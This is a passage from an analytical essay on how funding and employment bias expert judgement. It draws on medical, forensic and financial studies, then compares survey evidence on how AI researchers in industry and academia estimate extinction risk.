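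Medicine offers the most evidence, partly because most reports of clinical trials declare who paid for them. *Epistemic Corruption, the Pharmaceutical Industry, and the Body of Medical Science* describes the usual method, in which researchers collect trials of a class of drugs and compare the outcomes of those funded by industry with the rest. In 2017 Andreas Lundh and four colleagues pooled 75 papers of this kind, covering more than 8,000 trials, in *Industry sponsorship and research outcome*, a review for Cochrane, an international organisation that assesses medical evidence. Company-sponsored studies reported favourable efficacy results 1.27 times as often as other studies (95 per cent confidence interval 1.17 to 1.37) and favourable overall conclusions 1.34 times as often (1.19 to 1.51). At that second ratio, if 60 per cent of independent studies reached favourable conclusions, about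 80 per cent of sponsored ones would. The reviewers could pool only four papers on harms, and their estimate was too imprecise to support a conclusion.

Poor methods do not explain the difference. Lundh and colleagues found that sponsored and independent studies did equally well at allocating patients to treatments, following them up and reporting the outcomes they had measured. The sponsored studies were better at keeping people unaware of who was getting which treatment (blinding). Yet their conclusions agreed with their own results at only 0.83 times the rate of other studies, a problem that someone checking only the methods would have missed.

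The main weakness of this evidence is that nobody assigns sponsors to drugs at random, and companies may be good at picking drugs that work. To see how much this matters, suppose that half the drugs in independent trials work, and that these trials give favourable results for 90 per cent of the drugs that work and 30 per cent of those that don't. Then 60 per cent of all the drugs get favourable results, and a drug that gets one has a 75 per cent chance of working. Suppose also that 80 per cent of drugs get favourable results in company trials. If companies test the same mix of drugs, and all the extra favourable results go to drugs that don't work, a drug with a favourable result has only a 56 per cent chance of working. But if company trials are as accurate as independent ones, and 83 per cent of the drugs companies test work, the chance is 94 per cent. Favourable results are about 1.3 times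 as common in company trials in both cases, so that ratio can't show whether the trials are biased or the drugs are better.

Good selection cannot fully explain this, since it would not make a study's conclusions more favourable than its own results. More recent evidence suggests that the degree of company involvement also matters. *Industry Involvement and Transparency in the Most Cited Clinical Trials, 2019-2022* covers 409 trials with industry funding. The results favoured the sponsor in 92 per cent of the trials funded only by industry and in 80 per cent of those that also had other funders. However, the most-cited trials are an unusual sample, because doctors have more reason to cite a trial of a drug that works.

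Industry funding does not always inflate results. *Nonindustry-Sponsored Preclinical Studies on Statins Yield Greater Efficacy Estimates Than Industry-Sponsored Studies* pools 49 animal studies of statins, which are cholesterol-lowering drugs. The independent studies found larger benefits than the industry-sponsored ones, but 18 of 19 industry-sponsored studies drew conclusions that favoured the statin, compared with 21 of 28 independent ones, a difference just small enough to be explained by chance. A company has good reason to want accurate animal data, because taking a useless drug into human trials would lose it a great deal of money, but its interest in favourable results is stronger when it has something to sell.

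In the trials, sponsored and independent researchers usually studied different patients. Deborah Barnes and Lisa Bero avoided this problem in *Why Review Articles on the Health Effects of Passive Smoking Reach Different Conclusions* (1998) by comparing reviews of the same body of research. They collected 106 review articles and checked which authors had links to the tobacco industry. Of the 31 reviews by authors with such links, 29 concluded that passive smoking was not harmful, compared with 10 of the other 75. After controlling for each review's quality, peer-review status, topic and year, Barnes and Bero found that industry affiliation was the only factor that predicted the conclusion. The adjusted odds ratio was 88, although with so few reviews the confidence interval ran from 16 to 477.

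Passive smoking does harm health, so we can use these counts to estimate part of a likelihood ratio. Industry-affiliated authors denied the harm 94 per cent of the time. Even if they would always have denied it had it not existed, their denial was only 1.07 times as probable without the harm as with it, which makes it almost worthless as evidence. The same calculation for the other authors gives a ratio of up to 7.5. But the study doesn't show whether tobacco money changed anyone's mind, because the companies could have sought out scientists who already doubted the harm.

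### Experts who work for one side

To test whether payment changes experts' judgement, an experimenter has to assign the experts to sides. Murrie, Boccaccini and colleagues did this with 108 forensic psychologists and psychiatrists in *Are Forensic Experts Biased by the Side That Retained Them?* (2013). According to the Association for Psychological Science's *Forensic Experts May Be Biased By the Side That Retains Them*, the experts attended a two-day workshop on assessing sexually violent offenders in exchange for agreeing to do paid consulting for a state agency. Weeks later they returned, met a real attorney and scored offenders' risk from the same four case files. Some believed they were working for the prosecution and others for the defence.

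Experts who thought the prosecution had hired them tended to give higher risk scores than those who thought the defence had. The largest difference between the two groups' averages was 0.85 standard deviations. If the scores follow a bell curve, a difference that large means a randomly chosen prosecution expert would rate the offender as more dangerous than a randomly chosen defence expert about 73 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent if the groups did not differ. Not every expert was biased, and Murrie said that most people in this line of work try to be objective.

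Otzipka and Volbert (2026), in *The analysis of competing hypotheses and expert witness testimony*, point out that the effect was clearer on a checklist of psychopathic traits than on a more standardised measure of the risk of reoffending. They also cite an earlier study in which experts leaned towards their own side mainly when the evidence was ambiguous. An interest seems to have more influence when the rules for reaching a judgement leave more to the expert's discretion.

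Later experiments have produced weaker and less consistent results. Otzipka and Volbert randomly assigned 159 people with training in assessing witnesses to the defence, the accuser's lawyers or the court, and gave them a summary of a child abuse case. The groups did not differ significantly in how credible they rated the witness. Those working for the defence put more emphasis on evidence against the witness, but this result only just reached significance. Two earlier teams had tried to produce the bias with identical materials, and only one had succeeded. Many of Otzipka and Volbert's participants were students, who received a voucher for a few euros and had no prospect of further work from the side that hired them, so the experiment may understate any bias in court.

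Otzipka and Volbert mainly wanted to know whether a structured method could remove the bias. They asked half of the participants to list the evidence and rate it against several competing hypotheses, but this made no significant difference. Earlier attempts to get people to consider alternative explanations had also done little. These experiments give little reason to think that the self-examination Bengio asks of both sides would be enough.

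Hiding the employer from the expert may not be enough to prevent errors. In *The Potential of Blind Collaborative Justice* (Wong, Aharoni and colleagues, 2015), scientists estimated the probability that a defendant in an invented theft case had used a particular stairwell. The facts they were given implied one correct answer. Scientists assigned to the prosecution, which the evidence favoured, made larger errors than those assigned to the defence, but those who did not know their side did no better. There were 580 responses, and 88 per cent of those given without help were wrong. More education or consulting experience did not improve accuracy. Accuracy did improve when scientists saw the answer of a 12-member panel, whose members had exchanged their reasoning anonymously and agreed after two rounds. Lack of skill caused far more error here than loyalty did, which is a reason to question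 experts' skill as well as their motives.

Outside the laboratory, experts choose their clients. This produces a selection effect, a link between job and opinion that arises because people choose, or are chosen for, jobs that fit their existing views. Neal (2016), in *Are Forensic Experts Already Biased before Adversarial Legal Parties Hire Them?*, asked 206 forensic psychologists whose requests they would accept in death penalty cases. Most (140) would work for any of the defence, the prosecution and the court, and 42 would work for none of them. Another 18 would work for the defence, or for the defence and the court, but not for the prosecution, while nobody said they would refuse only the defence. These 18 averaged 2.0 on a nine-point scale of support for the death penalty, compared with 3.3 for those willing to work for anyone.

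These answers came from a postal survey, not actual cases, but they suggest that a defence expert's opinion can differ from a prosecution expert's before either is paid. Neal notes that the two effects can also reinforce each other if an expert who already leans one way then hears only that side's account of the case.

### Forecasts with money behind them

Stock analysts are a closer match than drug researchers for people who forecast the effects of AI. An investment bank may earn fees by underwriting a company's first sale of shares to the public, and then publish its own analyst's advice on whether to buy them. Michaely and Womack, in *Conflict of Interest and the Credibility of Underwriter Analyst Recommendations* (1999), followed 391 companies that went public in the United States in 1990 and 1991. They found 214 buy recommendations, 112 from the lead underwriter's analysts and 102 from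 other brokers. The table gives the average return on the recommended shares, minus the return on companies of similar size.

| Period | Underwriter's analyst says "buy" | Another broker's analyst says "buy" |
|---|---|---|
| 30 days before the recommendation | −1.6% | +4.1% |
| Three days around it | +2.7% | +4.4% |
| To 3 months after | +3.6% | +12.5% |
| To 6 months after | +3.2% | +13.8% |
| To 12 months after | −5.3% | +13.1% |

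The underwriter's analysts tended to recommend shares whose price had been falling, and a year later those shares had lagged behind the market, even though the analysts had studied the company closely before the sale. At 12 of 14 brokerage firms, recommendations for companies that were not clients did better than those for clients, so the problem was not that underwriters happened to employ weak analysts. Michaely and Womack also quote an internal Morgan Stanley memo proposing that staff not make "negative or controversial comments about our clients".

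The sample is fairly small, covers only two years of share sales, and doesn't show how the bias arose. Agrawal and Chen (2008), in *Do Analyst Conflicts Matter?*, point out that a company may choose an underwriter whose analyst already likes its stock. If several banks compete for the business and the one whose analyst is most favourable wins, that analyst will often be sincere but too optimistic.

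To get round this, Agrawal and Chen measured the shares of the employer's revenue that came from investment banking and from brokerage commissions, which an individual analyst could not affect. They examined more than 110,000 recommendations by over 4,000 analysts between 1994 and 2003. Analysts whose employers depended more on these businesses gave more favourable recommendations, and the influence of investment banking was strongest during the stock bubble of the late 1990s.

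In a companion paper, Agrawal and Chen found that conflicts of interest affected analysts' projections of long-term growth but not their short-term earnings forecasts. They suggest that analysts fear being exposed by the next quarterly results but have more leeway in long-term projections. Ulrike Malmendier and Devin Shanthikumar later used a similar contrast in *Do Security Analysts Speak in Two Tongues?* (2014), reasoning that analysts who were sincerely too optimistic would be so in both their recommendations and their earnings forecasts. Many analysts with a conflict combined glowing recommendations with cautious forecasts, which suggests that they were inflating their recommendations strategically.

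Medicine also uses forecasts, such as economic models that estimate whether a drug's future benefits justify its cost. *When Are Statins Cost-Effective in Cardiovascular Prevention?* reviews such models and reports that every evaluation sponsored by a drug company found that company's statin good value, even against competing statins. If two companies each find their own statin better value than the other's for the same patients at the same prices, at least one must be wrong. The link was weaker in the clinical trials, where company funding was associated with only a moderate increase in favourable results. Models require assumptions about the future, and a sponsor's hopes can influence those more easily than they can influence patients' measured outcomes.

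### Do audiences correct by the right amount?

Michaely and Womack concluded that investors did not discount underwriters' recommendations enough. Share prices rose by 1.7 percentage points less after an underwriter's recommendation than after anyone else's, a difference that was not quite statistically significant. A year later the gap between the two groups of shares was more than 18 points, so investors had initially discounted by only about a tenth of what was needed.

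Agrawal and Chen used a larger sample and reached a different conclusion. Prices responded less to an upgrade when the analyst's employer had more to gain from it. When an analyst with a strong conflict downgraded a stock, prices fell further than they did for other analysts, as one would expect if investors recognised a statement against interest. After a year, the performance of the recommended shares was not systematically related to the size of the conflict, so investors as a whole had discounted by about the right amount, even during the bubble.

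Some investors, however, are less careful than others. In *Are Small Investors Naive about Incentives?* (2007), Malmendier and Shanthikumar compared large and small trades on the New York Stock Exchange after analysts issued recommendations. Large traders bought after "strong buy", did nothing after "buy" and sold after "hold", and they were even more skeptical when the analyst's bank had underwritten the stock. Small traders discounted too little, following the recommendations literally by buying after "buy" and doing nothing after "hold". Trade size is only a rough guide to who made the trade, since an institution can split a large order into small ones. But the result would help explain how market prices can allow for analysts' interests while many individual investors do not, since professionals set the price. There is no comparable way for informed people's doubts about an AI executive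 to correct what everyone else believes.

Physicians trust a drug trial less when they are told that a company paid for it. Aaron Kesselheim and colleagues sent 503 American internists abstracts of invented trials of three invented drugs, and 269 replied. The researchers varied the quality of each trial and the funding disclosed in its abstract. *A Randomized Study of How Physicians Interpret Research Funding Disclosures* (2012) reports that physicians' odds of being willing to prescribe a drug were about half as high when the abstract said a company had funded the trial as when it named the National Institutes of Health, a government agency. Physicians also rated industry-funded trials as less rigorous than otherwise identical trials with no funding statement.

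It is hard to say whether Kesselheim's physicians discounted industry-funded trials too much, because an imaginary drug has no true effect to compare with their answers. Cochrane found that the usual checks on methods do not reveal sponsor bias, which supports discounting even an excellent industry-funded trial somewhat. But a sponsor has less room to influence the result of a large, well-blinded trial than of a small, sloppy one, and the physicians discounted both by similar amounts. They seem to have applied a fixed penalty for industry funding without considering what the funding could have affected.

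Later experiments have found less discounting. Céline Buffel du Vaure and colleagues (2014) found no evidence that disclosing funding or conflicts of interest had a large effect on French general practitioners' confidence in an abstract's conclusions. In a trial at a medical journal, Leslie John and colleagues (2019) showed authors' conflict of interest disclosures to some peer reviewers but not others, and found no significant effect on their ratings of the manuscripts. If company sponsorship biases conclusions at all, the readers in both studies discounted too little.

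Disclosure can also change what the adviser says. In *The Dirt on Coming Clean* (2005), Daylian Cain, George Loewenstein and Don Moore had people guess the value of a jar of coins that they could not see well, with help from advisers who had a closer look. Advisers who earned more when the guess was accurate suggested about $16.50 on average. Advisers who earned more when the guess was high suggested about $20 if their incentive was secret and about $24 if the guesser knew about it. Guessers discounted the advice more after disclosure, but by less than $3, while the advice rose by about $4. With disclosure, advisers earned more and guessers earned less than without it.

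This is partly the offsetting that the cheap-talk model predicts, but Cain and colleagues thought conscience might also be involved, since advisers may feel freer to exaggerate once the listener has been warned. The same three researchers found perverse effects of disclosure again in further experiments in 2011. But Sunita Sah and Loewenstein found in *Nothing to Declare* (2014) that when advisers could turn down the biased incentive, many did so rather than disclose it. Disclosure worked better by discouraging conflicts than by helping listeners correct for them. This is somewhat reassuring for a scientific panel that can choose members without large holdings, but chief executives cannot give up their interest in the company without giving up the job.

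### How a company can shape a field without anyone lying

Besides influencing individual experts and studies, an interest can affect which experts and studies exist. *Activity of the Tobacco Industry in Research and Scientific Literature* describes how the biggest American tobacco companies set up a research committee in 1954, on the advice of the public relations executive John W. Hill, and funded research to amplify scientists who doubted the link between smoking and disease. These scientists could be entirely honest, because the companies only needed them to have more money and attention than their colleagues.

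When researchers in a field disagree, a company can fund those whose views and methods suit it, without interfering in their work. Bak-Coleman, O'Connor and colleagues (2025) call this industrial selection in *The Risks of Industry Influence in Tech Research*. They say that drug companies supported only heart researchers whose methods tended to show that drugs for irregular heartbeat were safe and effective, and that many of these researchers became prominent as a result.

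A manufacturer's funding can reduce the share of studies that find its product harmful, even if the product is as harmful as before and no researcher changes methods or reports a false result. Suppose 100 researchers each publish one study a year on whether a product harms its users. Half run short experiments, 20 per cent of which find harm, and half run studies that follow people for years, 60 per cent of which find harm. Overall, 40 per cent of the studies find harm. The manufacturer then gives the first group enough money to triple its output. The field now publishes 200 studies a year, and the share that find harm drops to 30 per cent. If new researchers take up the two methods in proportion to the published studies, three quarters of the next generation will run short experiments, and with the same funding the share falls to 24 per cent.

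Bak-Coleman and colleagues think that something like this has already happened in research on social media. In many experiments, researchers ask people to stop using a platform for a few weeks, although harms such as depression may build up over years and would not disappear in that time. These experiments are also easier to run with a platform's cooperation. In one collaboration, Meta had to approve every experimental design, and the independent observer called the arrangement "independence by permission".

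Statistical standards can also be more lenient for some findings than for others. Bak-Coleman and colleagues report that Meta's researchers accepted a fairly weak threshold (p < 0.1) when looking for benefits to well-being. A joint study of the 2020 US election used a stricter one. It found 2.6 per cent fewer votes for Donald Trump among people who left the platform (p = 0.015), but the result was no longer significant after correction for the number of tests. The contrast shows how a body of research can be stricter about harms than about benefits even when each paper is defensible. It does not prove that anyone tilted the results, since different teams set the standards and correcting for many tests is good practice.

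A company can also fund sound research on a different problem, which Bak-Coleman and colleagues call industrial distraction. Tobacco companies paid for research on asbestos and lung cancer, and Coca-Cola paid for research on lack of exercise and obesity. Asbestos and inactivity do harm people. Bender's complaint that talk of extinction is a distraction could likewise be correct even if every researcher who studies extinction risk is sincere and competent.

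*The Risks of Industry Influence in Tech Research* is an argument supported by examples, mostly from social media and often from Meta, and it does not estimate how much company money has changed the field's conclusions. It reports that Meta's research blog names more than a thousand people whom the company has funded, while only 472 papers by independent academics acknowledge its money. The gap suggests that some funding goes undisclosed, but it compares people with papers. In January 2026 the same four researchers followed it with a more systematic count, *Industry Influence in High-Profile Social Media Research*. They found that about half of the social media research in leading journals had disclosable ties to industry, most of which were not disclosed.

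For AI itself, the nearest equivalent is Bosten and Kleinberg's study of language-processing papers. Industry affiliations were more common at the field's prestigious conferences than at its workshops. At EMNLP, a major conference, 35 per cent of papers had a company author, compared with 18 per cent of workshop papers. Fewer than 3 per cent of all papers came entirely from companies, so most industry involvement is through teams that mix company and university researchers. Bosten and Kleinberg counted affiliations but not grants, so a professor with company funding but no company post is not counted as having a conflict. They also did not compare the conclusions of the two groups of papers. There is therefore no figure for AI research comparable to Cochrane's 1.34, although their published data could be used to start calculating one. They recommend that the association behind these conferences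 require authors to provide a conflict of interest statement, as most scientific disciplines already do.

Funders outside industry can also cause industrial selection. A foundation that funded only researchers who worry about extinction risk would enlarge that part of the field in the same way, again without anyone having to lie.

### From trial results to AI risk

Disputes about AI risk are mostly about forecasts, and the evidence above suggests that interests affect forecasts more than trial results. The forensic experts disagreed most on the less standardised scale, and the stock analysts' conflicts of interest affected long-term projections that no quarterly report would soon contradict. Someone who estimates the chance that AI will cause human extinction likewise has no scoring manual and is unlikely to be contradicted by results soon. Interests therefore probably bias statements about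 AI risk more than sponsorship biases the conclusions of drug trials.

How much more is uncertain. In the earlier calculation, a disinterested expert's warning raised a listener's belief from 10 to 47 per cent. If an interest made false warnings 1.34 times as likely, borrowing the Cochrane figure, and left true ones unchanged, the listener should end up at 40 per cent, a modest discount. Industry-affiliated reviewers denied the harm of passive smoking about seven times as often as other reviewers. If an interest made false warnings seven times as likely, the listener should end up at only 11 per cent. The same arithmetic applies to reassurances from people whose employers would lose by regulation. Most of the disagreement about how far to discount speakers on AI is over whether they are more like drug companies or tobacco companies, which the medical literature does not settle.

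A correction based on these studies could also go in the wrong direction. A drug company wants its drug to look effective and a prosecutor wants the offender to look dangerous, so researchers in those fields knew which answer the interest favoured before they measured anything. The favoured answer is fairly clear for a skeptic whose employer opposes licensing, but much less clear for a chief executive who warns of danger. The studies can suggest how strongly an interest biases judgement, but not in which direction it would bias that executive.

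Finally, medicine and finance had some way of finding out who was right. Passive smoking turned out to be harmful, and the shares that underwriters recommended did badly. Comparing company employees with academics could show that the two groups disagree about extinction risk, but not which group was biased. It also could not separate the effect of the job from the selection effect, because AI researchers have not been randomly assigned to employers. Murrie's experiment suggests that the job can matter, and Neal's survey suggests that selection does too. People have presumably also considered their beliefs about whether AI is dangerous when deciding where to work.

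## Do AI researchers' views on risk differ by employer?

If companies exaggerate the danger of AI and their staff come to believe it, industry researchers should give higher estimates of extinction risk than university researchers. If company salaries lead people to play the danger down, industry researchers' estimates should be lower. Several surveys have asked both groups about this risk.

### A median of 5 per cent in both groups

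Katja Grace, who leads the research project AI Impacts, has surveyed AI researchers four times since 2016. Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) report the 2023 survey in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, and compare respondents in industry with those in academia. They wrote to everyone they could reach who had published in 2022 at five leading AI conferences or in one journal, and offered $50 for taking part. They received 2,778 replies from about 18,500 working addresses, a response rate of 15 per cent.

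Grace and colleagues asked respondents to suppose that machines will some day do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, and to divide 100 per cent among five long-run outcomes for humanity, from extremely good to extremely bad (for example, human extinction). The median respondent gave the worst outcome 5 per cent in both industry and academia. The survey also asked directly about the probability that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of power. The median was again 5 per cent in both groups, so neither prediction holds for the typical respondent. The result fits Alexander's claim that experts outside the companies are just as worried as those inside.

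Industry researchers thought an extremely good outcome slightly more likely than academics did, with a median estimate of 12.75 per cent compared with 10 per cent. People tend to answer such questions in round numbers, so a median of 12.75 probably means that industry respondents split almost evenly between lower answers such as 10 and higher ones such as 15. If so, a few different answers could have moved the median to a figure such as 10 or 15.

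Some other characteristics predicted respondents' estimates better than their employer did. People who had been undergraduates in Asia gave a median estimate of 10 per cent for the probability of extinction, twice the median for those who had been undergraduates in Europe or North America. The median was 9 per cent among respondents who had thought a lot about the question and 5 per cent among those who had thought little about it.

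But groups with the same median can still disagree. Grace and colleagues report only medians for industry and academia. Estimates of extinction risk vary so widely that the average on the most general version of the question is 16 per cent, three times the median. Suppose that in one group of 100 people, 40 say 0 per cent, 20 say 5 and 40 say 10, while in another, 40 say 1 per cent, 20 say 5 and 40 say 50. Both groups have a median of 5 per cent, but their averages are 5 and 21. Industry and academia could differ in this way, and the published medians would not show it.

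*Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*, AI Impacts' summary of the 2024 edition, describes researchers' views in its subtitle as "uncertain, unsafe, and sooner than we thought". The summary does not divide the answers by employer, so this section relies on the 2023 comparison, although opinion has probably moved since then. In 2023, 35 per cent of respondents said slower progress would make them most optimistic about humanity's future, while 38 per cent chose faster progress. In *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*, Sandle (2026) reported in November on a new survey in which more than half of the AI researchers favoured slowing or stopping frontier development. The two surveys used different questions, but a gap between employers could have opened in the meantime.

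### The people who did not reply

Few industry researchers took part. Grace and colleagues looked up public information on 369 people who had responded and 589 who had not, and found that people in industry responded at only 61 per cent of the base rate, which implies that roughly 9 per cent of them replied. Sandkühler, Stewart and colleagues write in the journal version of *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* that most groups responded at similar rates, with industry the largest exception.

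The shortage of industry replies hardly affects the overall median, because those who did reply gave the same median as the academics. It matters more for the comparison between the two groups, since the nine in ten who didn't reply may think differently. A reader commenting on Grace's *Survey of 2,778 AI authors* (2024) raised this objection to the survey as a whole, arguing that many AI researchers are not very concerned about the risks and that these researchers, who would have answered differently, may not have opened the survey.

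In AI Impacts' *FAQ* on the survey's methods, Grace replies that the invitation mentioned only "the future of AI progress", and that 95 per cent of those who answered any question reached the end. She adds that the median estimate of the chance of extinction was also 5 per cent among respondents who had thought little or very little about the social effects of smarter-than-human machines. This is her best evidence, since people who have barely considered a subject are unlikely to join or avoid a survey because of it.

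Some researchers did decline the survey because of their opinions. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, told Scientific American that he read the questions and declined because many of them took an "AI-doomer, existential-risk perspective" (*AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*). Grace knows of a few such cases, and a tiny informal poll suggested to her that they might make up about a tenth of non-respondents.

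If a tenth of the non-respondents skipped the survey because they thought the risk was zero, and the rest resembled the people who replied, the median for the whole group would be the answer now at about the 45th percentile of respondents. According to Grace, that answer is still 5 per cent on the extinction question. Skeptics would have to be avoiding the survey in much larger numbers to explain the result.

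Nobody knows whether opinions about risk stopped more people in industry than in academia from responding to the survey. Margaret Mitchell, chief ethics scientist at the AI company Hugging Face, ignored her invitation for a different reason. She told Scientific American that she generally doesn't respond to strangers who email asking her to do more work.

### Questions on which the groups differ

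AI experts at universities and those at private companies differ most clearly in how much they trust AI companies. The Pew Research Center, an American polling organisation, surveyed 1,013 AI experts living in the United States between August and October 2024. It found them among the authors and presenters at 21 conferences, including some on business, policy and ethics (McClain, Kennedy and colleagues, 2025, *How the U.S. Public and AI Experts View Artificial Intelligence*). The results represent only the people who responded. Sixty per cent of the university experts had little or no confidence in US companies to develop and use AI responsibly, compared with 39 per cent of those at private companies (*Views of risks, opportunities and regulation of AI*, a chapter of the same report). The two groups had similar views of the government's ability to regulate AI, so the university experts were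 not simply more distrustful of institutions in general.

The 21-point gap is what we would expect if loyalty to an employer or industry affected people's judgement. But almost two in five company experts doubted that companies would behave responsibly, which comes close to speaking against their own interests.

Pew also found a gap between male and female experts that has no obvious connection to money. 63 per cent of the men and 36 per cent of the women expected AI to have a positive effect on the United States over the next 20 years. If companies employ a higher proportion of men than universities do, this gap could explain some of the difference between employers. Pew's simple percentages do not separate differences by sex from differences by employer.

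*What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger survey, which a team at University College London ran in the summer of 2024. The team emailed 99,516 authors of AI papers and analysed 4,260 replies, about 77 per cent of them from people in universities or research organisations. Researchers in firms were more likely to agree that the public worries too much about the risks of AI. But similar proportions in every sector thought that most people do not understand those risks.

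O'Donovan and colleagues also asked researchers an open question about what worried them most. Only 3 per cent named existential risk, and Karanam, in *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*, adds that this share was consistent between academia and industry. This is compatible with Grace's median of 5 per cent, because someone who thinks AI has a one in 20 chance of causing extinction may still worry most about misinformation, which is already happening.

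Severin Field surveyed 111 experts for *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), asking them to rate statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). The table lists his averages alongside the other surveys' results.

| Survey and question | Universities | Industry |
|---|---|---|
| Grace and colleagues: median probability of extinction or similar | 5% | 5% |
| Grace and colleagues: median probability of an extremely good outcome | 10% | 12.75% |
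| McClain and colleagues: little or no confidence in companies | 60% | 39% |
| O'Donovan and colleagues: hype is the main worry | 4% | 7% |
| O'Donovan and colleagues: environmental harm is the main worry | 2% | 0% |
| O'Donovan and colleagues: companies should train AI only on work whose creators explicitly agree | 47% | 43% |
| Field: catastrophic risks are overstated (average, 1 to 5) | 3.27 | 3.57 |
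| Field: technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks (average, 1 to 5) | 3.95 | 3.71 |

Most of these gaps are small, and some are the opposite of what company interests would suggest. Researchers in firms were more likely than academics to name hype as their main worry, even though hype helps companies raise money. Almost nobody in a firm mentioned environmental harm, which is more consistent with the influence of company interests, but few academics mentioned it either.

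Field's industry respondents leaned slightly towards skepticism, but they made up only 16 per cent of his sample, or at most 18 people, so a gap of 0.3 points could easily be chance. His safety researchers differed much more, averaging 1.57 on whether catastrophic risks are overstated. They were an even smaller group, and Field recruited most of them through a Cambridge fellowship with which he was affiliated. People who already think AI is dangerous are more likely to apply for such a fellowship, so much of the difference is probably a selection effect. Field also found that the least concerned experts were the least familiar with ideas from AI safety research. He takes this to mean that better explanations might help, but people also tend to read more about a danger once they believe in it.

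All of these comparisons group the staff of frontier AI companies with other people in industry, most of whom have less at stake. Researchers at a bank and at OpenAI both count as industry, so unusual opinions at a few frontier companies could go unnoticed.

### Who paid for the survey?

Critics have also questioned the interests of the researchers who run these surveys. Open Philanthropy, a foundation that supports effective altruist causes, funded the 2023 survey, and Scientific American reported that AI Impacts had also received money from Effective Altruism Funds. The acknowledgements list Tegmark and Kokotajlo among the many people who helped. O'Donovan and colleagues point out that the organisation behind the survey focuses on existential risk, and think that asking experts for probabilities of extinction makes the findings less valuable. Tim van Erven, a machine-learning researcher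 at the University of Amsterdam, took part and later regretted it because the questions did not say how AI was supposed to cause extinction.

Grace accepts that funding is a reasonable concern in general, but says money for this kind of work has been easy to find, so she has little incentive to please any particular funder. Much of the money went to respondents, and she thinks it would be strange to spend about $100,000 on reducing bias and then feel obliged to reintroduce it. She also told Scientific American that she had written one of the best pieces on the arguments against expecting AI to cause extinction.

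This is a good answer to the charge that she adjusted the results for money, but a weaker answer to the milder charge that funders and surveyors share an outlook. A foundation that worries about extinction will tend to support people who think extinction is worth asking about. This would affect the choice of questions, which are available for critics to read, and critics have read them.

AI Impacts criticises the UCL survey in turn. O'Donovan and colleagues report a response rate of 7.6 per cent, but that counts everyone who started the survey. The 4,260 replies they analysed came from only about 4 per cent of the people they invited. They offered no payment and, according to Grace, do not appear to report any effort to measure whether respondents were typical.

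The critics have a stronger case that wording affected the answers. Grace and colleagues asked some respondents when machines would outperform humans at every task, and others when every occupation would become fully automatable. The two events are nearly the same, but the forecasts gave a 50% chance by 2047 for tasks and by 2116 for occupations. Respondents who named a year for a given probability expected machines to reach human level at all tasks in 17 years, while those who named a probability for a given year expected it in 34 years.

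The answers to the extinction questions were inconsistent. One randomly chosen group gave a median estimate of 5 per cent for the chance that future AI advances would cause human extinction or similar disempowerment. Another gave a median of 10 per cent for the chance that human inability to control advanced AI would cause the same outcome. Losing control of AI is only one way that AI advances could cause it, so the second probability cannot be higher than the first. The average was also higher for the second question, at 19.4 per cent against 16.2, and with this many respondents the difference is unlikely to be chance. At least some of the researchers were evidently reacting to the vividness of the description instead of calculating a probability.

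Other wordings might have lowered the figures. Grace and colleagues cite a study in which college graduates' estimates of existential risk from AI differed by a factor of nearly a million depending on the wording, and were much lower when the question included examples of very unlikely events. Grace and colleagues doubt that AI researchers would react so strongly, partly because researchers who had thought more about AI risk gave higher numbers. But they also say that people may think about the risk because they are already worried, which weakens this argument.

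The wording matters less for the comparison between employers. Grace and colleagues assigned the versions at random, so company and university researchers faced the same mix of questions. If the wording inflated the answers, it probably did so in both groups. Someone who thinks the wording made the 5 per cent figure far too high can still accept that the two groups gave similar answers.

### Selection, inside knowledge and the famous few

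Even a large and reliable gap between employers could come entirely from the selection effect. Suppose 1,000 people finish doctorates in AI, and 400 of them are worried about catastrophe. If 30 per cent of the worried and 60 per cent of the others take company jobs, industry gets 120 worried researchers and 360 unworried ones, so 25 per cent of its new staff are worried. The other 520 stay in universities, and 280 of them, or 54 per cent, are worried. A survey would find a gap of 29 points even though nobody had changed their mind.

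Researchers in companies may also know more, because they can work with models that outsiders have not seen and watch how seriously their colleagues take safety tests. If Pew's company experts trust companies more because they have seen careful work, their opinion deserves more weight than the academics'. But each has seen only a small part of the industry and may have generalised from a conscientious team.

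Equal medians do not rule out bias either, because different effects can cancel out. Some people join AI companies to make the technology safer. If they arrive more worried than average, and a salary and shares then make them less worried, they could end up with the same estimates as academics even though the job had biased them. Academics are also a poor control group. They may have company grants or former students in company jobs, and many write papers with company researchers, as Bosten and Kleinberg's figures show. Comparing the two groups cannot reveal a bias they share.

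Selection also affects the field as a whole. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) warns that surveys of AI researchers may overrepresent people who are optimistic about the field's potential, since they are more likely to enter it. This bias would tend to make both groups too hopeful about AI's benefits. Its effect on their estimates of extinction risk is less clear, because someone who expects AI to become very powerful may find both very good and catastrophic outcomes easier to imagine.

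The surveys are least informative about the people whose motives are most in dispute. Bengio is among the participants who agreed to be named in Grace's paper, but his answers carry the same weight as those of anyone else who received the same questions. A few chief executives could hold strongly biased opinions without changing the industry median. The typical industry respondent has a salary and perhaps some shares, while a founder may own a stake worth billions and have spent years telling investors what the company will become. A stake that large might affect someone's views in ways that a salary does not.

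Grace promised her respondents anonymity, so company researchers could not expect their answers to influence customers or politicians. The survey is therefore a reasonable test of whether working in industry changes what people believe. It cannot test whether executives and prominent skeptics say what they believe in public. LeCun was talking about public statements when he implied that some AI companies were lying about existential risk.

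## Do skeptics employed by industry play the risk down?

Comparing what a skeptic said in public before, during and after a job can help show whether the salary shaped his statements. Yann LeCun is the obvious case to examine because he is the most prominent skeptic among AI researchers and has recently changed employers.

### LeCun at Meta and afterwards

LeCun has been a professor at New York University since 2003, according to a biography published by Aleph. He joined Facebook, now Meta, in 2013, founded its AI research laboratory and left at the end of 2025, as Analytics Insight's *Ex-Meta AI Chief Yann LeCun Secures $1.03B for New AI Startup AMI* reports. A clear statement from him about extinction risk from before 2013 would be the best evidence that his opinion did not come from Meta. But the wider public debate only grew quickly in 2014, when the philosopher Nick Bostrom published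 *Superintelligence*, and LeCun already worked at Facebook by then.

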